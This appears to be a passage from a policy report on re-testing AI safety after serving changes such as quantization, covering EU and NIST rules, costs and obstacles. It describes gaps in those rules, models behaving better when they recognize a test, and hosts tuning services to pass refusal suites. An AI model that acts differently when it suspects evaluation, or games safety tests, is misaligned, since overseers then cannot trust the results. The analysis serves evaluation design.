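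Developers must carry out the full assessment before release and repeat it whenever there is good reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds. The chapter's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power at inference, new kinds of use and serious incidents. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. METR (2025) has written an example of the kind of framework the Code asks for, with trigger points for both lighter and full evaluations.

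These rules are weak on changes that save computing power, for two reasons. Their examples include an increase in inference computing but not a decrease, although companies save money by lowering precision and effort. The rules do cover a material change in the model's "propensities", which would include its willingness to refuse, but a developer normally has to test refusals to find out that they have changed. Requiring a test after such a change therefore doesn't help the developer decide when to test.

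The chapter also sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators, and the developer need not publish a summary of the report on it. To qualify, the model must score no higher on capability benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The chapter doesn't give the margin as a number. A quantized copy could easily meet the benchmark condition, since it is usually a little less capable. Whether it meets the second condition depends on what the developer knows, and the benchmarks don't measure refusals. The copies in Kadadekar's quantization study that kept their quality but lost their refusals would have passed the benchmark check.

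After a model is released, the monitoring rules require its developer to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify for the lighter regime are exempt. Testing these two versions helps evaluators find out what a model could do at worst, but the rules guarantee them access to the version most people use only if it is one of the two.

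### US guidance and company rules

US federal guidance on these tests is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to test a particular configuration. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments on a draft about automated benchmarks until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes a statistical model for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and demonstrates it on 22 models. A more precise estimate would reduce the number of prompts needed per path. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft, which gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations. The method could suit a company that wants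 to test its own app, but the company would still have to choose which configurations to test.

The best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover refusal tests, other tests of safeguards, or evaluations of agents. It refers readers to other documents for agents. Evaluators therefore have the least shared guidance in the areas where they seem to need it most, since the measurements in earlier sections showed some of the largest differences between configurations there.

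OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, like the EU's Code, is mainly designed to catch a model that has become more capable. It doesn't list changes to the inference engine or numerical precision as triggers for new tests.

### Obstacles

Cost depends on the kind of test. Sending 110,000 chat prompts is cheap for a large developer, at about $1,100 if each exchange used 1,000 tokens priced at $10 per million. Agent tests cost far more. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000 each, so 144 such runs would cost about $2.4 million. Testing also takes staff time. Under the EU's Code, 20 working days is an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. One team would need more than 11 years to test 144 configurations at that pace, though later rounds would go faster because the team could reuse its design. Even cheap tests need human review, since most of the changed labels that Kadadekar checked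 by hand were scoring errors.

Repeated testing can also make a test less informative. Once prompts have leaked into training data, a model may learn to refuse those specific prompts. Every path would then refuse them, and the suite would miss differences on other requests. Developers can keep the prompts private and replace some of them regularly. Replacing prompts adds little work in a paired design, since both configurations get the new ones at the same time, but developers must keep the old reference running with its exact weights and software. The EU's Code forbids developers to train on outside evaluators' test data without permission. NIST has begun to test models on data they haven't seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but the programme will start with large models that process images.

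Users' conversations would make the most realistic test, but they are private. Anthropic, whose privacy rules hampered its investigation in 2025, has said it will build tools to investigate complaints without sacrificing users' privacy. Without reading any text, a developer can compare paths by the length of their answers, the share of answers that stop midway and the share that the classifiers block. These measures would have revealed some of the faults that Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis found at commercial providers, but they wouldn't reveal that a model had answered a request it should have refused.

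A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Comparing paths partly corrects for this. If the model suspects a test equally often on both paths, and this raises its refusal rate by the same amount on each, the difference between the rates is still correct even though both are too high. The comparison doesn't work when two products have different system prompts, since one prompt may make the test look more like real use. The service can also recognize a test, as Meta's does when it restricts a key. The developer can exempt its test accounts from such rules, but then the test omits a safeguard that users face.

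When a model has open weights, the company that knows the serving configuration is usually not the one that ran the safety tests. Under the EU's Code, the signatory that puts the model on the market takes on the commitments. Signatories are asked to cooperate with "downstream" companies, but a company that only hosts the weights has no testing duty under the Code. The host is in the best position to run the paired suite, because it knows when it has changed the engine or the precision, but it needs the prompts and the reference's answers. Moonshot already publishes a check of this kind for tool calls. Publishing a refusal suite would be riskier, because a host could tune its service to pass and the prompts would soon leak.

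The developer could instead keep the prompts secret and test the hosts as an ordinary customer. Testing the 19 endpoints that *Token Arena* found for gpt-oss-120b would take about 14,500 prompts per round, which is affordable. But the developer would be paying to check other companies' services, some of which compete with its own. If it found that one host's version had lost most of the model's refusals, it could publish the result and warn customers, but it couldn't recall the weights.
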